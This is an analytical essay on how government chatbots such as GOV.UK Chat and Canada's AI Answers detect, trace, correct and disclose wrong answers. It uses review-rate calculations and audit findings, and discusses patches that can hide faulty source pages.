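People outside the team that runs a chatbot cannot reliably find errors in its answers. If a chatbot gets a question wrong only occasionally, a critic who tries the question may get the right answer and miss the error. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* transparency record of October 2025, which dates from the app pilot, the chatbot's own team could read the logs but had no agreements to share them. An official at the tax authority would have had to rely on that team to find out what answers the chatbot was giving about tax.

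In the record's entry on human review, the reviewer is the user, who can see which pages an answer came from and is encouraged to check them. In experiments, most people did not open such links, so this kind of review will miss many errors.

Feedback buttons help a little. Canada.ca's *Iterative design for AI help applications* recommends asking users whether an answer was good or needs improvement, and those who say it needs improvement could then choose whether it was unclear, incomplete, incorrect or off the point. This is better than the survey in the US tax agency's collections chatbot, which had no space for comments. But someone who believes a wrong answer will probably rate it as good. The Canadian options also don't include "the page is wrong", although a user who follows the link may be the first to notice an error there.

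### Two wrong answers a month

Suppose people ask about the heating grant's income limit 40 times a month, and the chatbot gets it wrong 5% of the time. That makes two wrong answers in an average month. If reviewers read a random 30% of conversations, they have a 70% chance of missing each wrong answer and a 49% chance of missing both. The chance that they read at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.7² = 51%

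The table repeats the calculation with real review rates. GDS published its rates for the trials of GOV.UK Chat, and the Canada.ca Experience Office did the same for AI Answers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported how many telephone calls the Canada Revenue Agency's evaluators reviewed.

| | Share reviewed | Chance of reviewing at least one of two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada Revenue Agency, telephone calls, 2024–25 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
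| GOV.UK Chat, web pilot | 4.5% | 9% |
| AI Answers, third trial | 36% | 59% |
| GOV.UK Chat, app pilot | 50% | 75% |

These chances assume random samples, which the trials may not have used, and reviewers who recognise every wrong answer they read. If reviewers recognise only half, a 30% review has a 28% chance of catching at least one of the two. Over three months, reviewers who recognise every wrong answer they read have an 88% chance of catching at least one, but by then six people have had a wrong answer.

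If the grant page has the wrong limit, the chatbot may repeat it in all 40 answers. A review of 30% of the answers would include about 12, all matching the page, so at least one reviewer has to know the rule to catch the error.

Once reviewers find a wrong answer, they can search the logs for similar questions instead of relying on chance. The Government Digital Service (GDS) also has software that monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for staff to check. This could work much better than random sampling, but GDS has not published how many errors the software catches or misses.

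### Finding the cause and the owner

In the third Canadian trial, answers to follow-up questions were 2% more likely to contain errors, and the team was still investigating why when it published the results. GOV.UK Chat's logs should make the causes of errors easier to trace, because they record details of the model's individual responses as well as the final answer.

If a wrong answer came from a web page, the next step is to find out who can change that page. Blank and Osofsky found two arrangements among the US agencies they interviewed. In some, a central team supplied text for the website, the chatbot and sometimes the call centre, so one correction could reach all of them. In others, the chatbot's team wrote its own answers and had to keep track of legal changes itself, so the chatbot's answers could differ from what callers heard. One official said updates were easier when the law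 had just changed than when guidance gradually went out of date, because nothing prompted a review in the second case.

Canadian government policy makes departmental heads of communications accountable for accuracy, according to Côté in the Canada School of Public Service video. That gives the AI Answers team someone to contact in each department, although that person may have to ask a policy team what the income limit is. The senior owner of GOV.UK Chat, a director at the Government Digital Service, can have the chatbot changed but depends on other departments to correct their guidance.

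### Faults that Canadian graders found

The best evidence that a chatbot can lead to better pages comes from the third trial of AI Answers, in which staff from four partner departments graded answers about their own subjects. The employment department's graders found outdated instructions for submitting forms to Service Canada, which handles federal benefits. They also found gaps in the information for employees about Records of Employment, the forms employers issue when someone stops working. Graders from the Treasury Board Secretariat found that their pages had gaps and that some instructions were not in plain language.

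The departments' web teams had not noticed these problems, and several began to correct their pages. The Experience Office does not say how many pages had faults, how many teams finished the work, or whether anyone asked the chatbot the same questions again afterwards.

The questions led the experts to pages that people were having trouble with, which is useful on such a large site, though the experts might have found these faults by reading the pages without a chatbot. The comments that visitors leave on Canada.ca can also help identify such pages, but a comment does not make an expert compare an answer with the rule.

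One partner observed that AI Answers gave confusing responses when the source page was unclear. These responses had the accidental benefit of exposing unclear pages, which may be lost with better models. A strong model can often work out what a muddled page means and answer correctly, so graders see nothing wrong and people who read the page stay confused. The team could prevent this by having the model report, without showing the user, whenever it had to guess what a page meant or choose between pages that disagreed.

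### Did GOV.UK Chat lead to better GOV.UK pages?

By May 2026, people had asked GOV.UK Chat more than 40,000 questions in its two public pilots and its first weeks in the app. The Government Digital Service says that studying conversation logs is central to improving the chatbot, but its accounts of the pilots, the launch and the later design work do not mention any GOV.UK page that was changed because of those questions. At the launch, it promised to use what it learned "to make public services work better for everyone", which could include better pages.

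In an earlier trial, GOV.UK Chat sometimes could not answer because the relevant page was too long, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. The team responded by splitting the text into smaller pieces before giving it to the model. This was a sensible way to improve the chatbot, but it did not shorten the page for people who read it directly.

Staff also used logs to redesign the chatbot's conversations. Kowalczyk explains in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* that an analysis of logs from a system connected to all GOV.UK content found that it could misinterpret what people needed when it answered immediately. Better pages might not have solved that problem, since the chatbot needed to find out more before it answered.

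Departments may have improved some pages without announcing it. Content designers and subject experts from several departments helped to assess GOV.UK Chat's answers, and they could have corrected their own pages afterwards, as the Canadians began to do. GDS could show whether this happened by publishing how many faults in GOV.UK pages the chatbot's questions had exposed and how many of those faults departments had fixed.

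### Errors that people found but did not correct

The Canada Revenue Agency spent far more time checking its telephone advice than acting on the errors it found. In 2024–25 it reported spending more than 130,000 hours evaluating calls, which led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. That is about one hour for every 59 hours of evaluation, and less than 30 minutes a year for each agent. Some of the evaluators' feedback consisted only of website links or a brief note. When the feedback was more specific, auditors could not confirm that anybody had acted on it.

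The auditors also found that after an evaluator identified misinformation given to a caller, nobody corrected it with the caller. They mention only one caller, so it is unclear how often this happened. If the call was about the person's own account, the agency would have known whom to call back.

The US tax agency's collections chatbot had been running for more than three years when the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tested it in March 2025. That June, TIGTA told managers about broken links and inadequate responses, and the managers began to fix them. The agency could have found the broken links without an auditor, because software can check a website for them every night.

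The IRS says it has corrected the links and responses, but TIGTA (2026) lists the recommendation as open. This may be because the recommendation also calls for a search box in the Spanish version, which the IRS had only asked its contractor to add. Contractors can slow down other repairs too. In July 2025 the IRS asked the supplier of its chat system to find out why the system's reports miscalculated chat lengths, and in December they were still looking for the cause.

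### Testing a repair

After an official corrects a page, someone should check that the page has the right figure and that the chatbot uses the new text. GOV.UK's publishing system automatically sends each new or updated page to GOV.UK Chat's index, and AI Answers downloads pages as it needs them. But AI Answers also draws on earlier answers that experts have approved, and one of those could still contain the old figure.

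A repair to the model or its instructions needs more testing. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and the repair did nothing, it will still answer correctly 95% of the time. It would get 20 answers in a row right about 36% of the time, and 59 in a row about 5% of the time. So the team should ask the question about 60 times and look for any error. Asking one at a time would take about 11 minutes at GOV.UK Chat's average speed in the pilots, plus the time to mark the answers.

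The team should test the question in several phrasings, because real users will word it differently. It should also retry related questions that the chatbot previously answered correctly, because an instruction that corrects the limit for single people could easily cause a mistake about couples.

### Telling people who got the wrong answer

GOV.UK Chat staff could contact many of the people the chatbot misinforms. Users sign in to the app, which uses a code linked to their login to group their exchanges into a conversation history. Under its *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice of October 2025, the Government Digital Service keeps conversations on its servers for 12 months, even if users clear the history from their phones. Staff could find everyone who received a particular wrong answer and add a correction to their histories.

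Neither the privacy notice nor the transparency record describes such a procedure. In the record's section on appeals, GDS says only that the chatbot makes no decisions and summarises guidance. That explains why there is no formal appeal, but someone who gave a house to her sister because the chatbot said no tax was due would still want to know about the mistake, since she might have time to set money aside for the bill.

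AI Answers requires no account, so the team usually cannot contact the person who asked, even though each conversation has an identifier. The team could instead publish a notice in the chatbot and on the source page: "From 3 to 20 March, some answers gave the wrong income limit for the heating grant." People would learn to ignore the notices if there were too many, so agencies could keep them for errors that might cost someone money or make them miss a deadline.

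### Archives, dates and test questions

None of the US agencies that Blank and Osofsky studied published an archive of changes to its tool's questions and answers or appeared to be planning one. Some kept old versions internally. Two people who asked the same question a month apart could get different answers, and without a public archive they would have no way to find out when or why the text changed.

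Blank and Osofsky recommend public archives that explain each change, and note that the IRS has already promised one for some of its frequently asked questions. For a scripted chatbot, the agency could publish every version of every answer. For a generative one, it could keep old versions of the source pages and a public list of model changes, known mistakes and repairs.

A list of corrections would not have to reveal the chatbot's instructions. The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains why the team published most of the chatbot's code but kept the instructions private. Testing had shown that the instructions would give attackers a significant advantage, and they contained inflammatory examples of what the chatbot must not do. The team also deleted past references to the private material, which removed part of the code's history. An entry such as "20 March: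 corrected the income limit for couples; about 30 conversations affected" would give an attacker almost nothing. The main drawbacks of publishing it would be staff time and embarrassment.

Blank and Osofsky also want each answer to state the effective date of its information. A useful date would be the day an official last confirmed the rule, which requires someone to check it. A generative chatbot could easily add the current date, but that would show only when it wrote the answer. An answer based on three pages might need three dates.

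If an agency published its test questions and ideal answers, outsiders could check whether those answers were right. GDS has sets of questions with ideal answers but had not published them as of October 2025. A tax charity, for example, could check the answers on capital gains. Developers could tune a chatbot to do well on published questions, so the agency would need to keep others secret. It would also have to update the ideal answers whenever a rule changed, or the test would mark correct answers as wrong.

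Naming an owner for each page would make the other remedies easier, since someone would be responsible for confirming dates and dealing with reports. The main difficulty would be keeping the list of owners current, because people change jobs and ministries merge. Listing a job title instead of a person would help, as long as someone reassigns the page when that job is abolished.

### When a patch hides a faulty page

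Canadian departments give AI Answers special instructions, so they can correct the chatbot without correcting the page. Suppose the heating-grant page still has the old limit of £20,000, and the team instructs the chatbot to say £18,000. People who ask the chatbot now get the right limit, but people who read the page, or ask a commercial assistant that relies on it, still get the wrong one. The graders also stop seeing the wrong answers that would have reminded them that the page needs work.

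The patch can also go out of date. If the limit rises to £19,000 in April and an official updates only the page, the chatbot may keep giving the old figure of £18,000.

If the page is correct but the model keeps confusing income before and after tax, patching its instructions to explain the difference fixes the actual fault. A temporary patch is also reasonable when the page is wrong and correcting it needs several days of approvals. The Canadian team's budget-day instructions met a similar need, but the team has not said whether it later removed them.

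A team can find out what a patch is doing by turning it off in a test version and asking the question again. If the answer becomes wrong, someone should check the source page, because the patch may be hiding an error there. Each patch should therefore have a reason, an owner, a review date and, if a page is at fault, a link to the unfinished correction. A review date is safer than automatic expiry, which could bring the wrong answer back before anyone has fixed the page.

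GDS does not make fixes for single questions, so it is less likely to hide a wrong figure in this way, but GOV.UK Chat may keep repeating the figure until the department corrects its page. The British approach is better if the department does that within a day, because readers of the page benefit too. A patch would at least give chatbot users the right figure in the meantime if the correction took six months.
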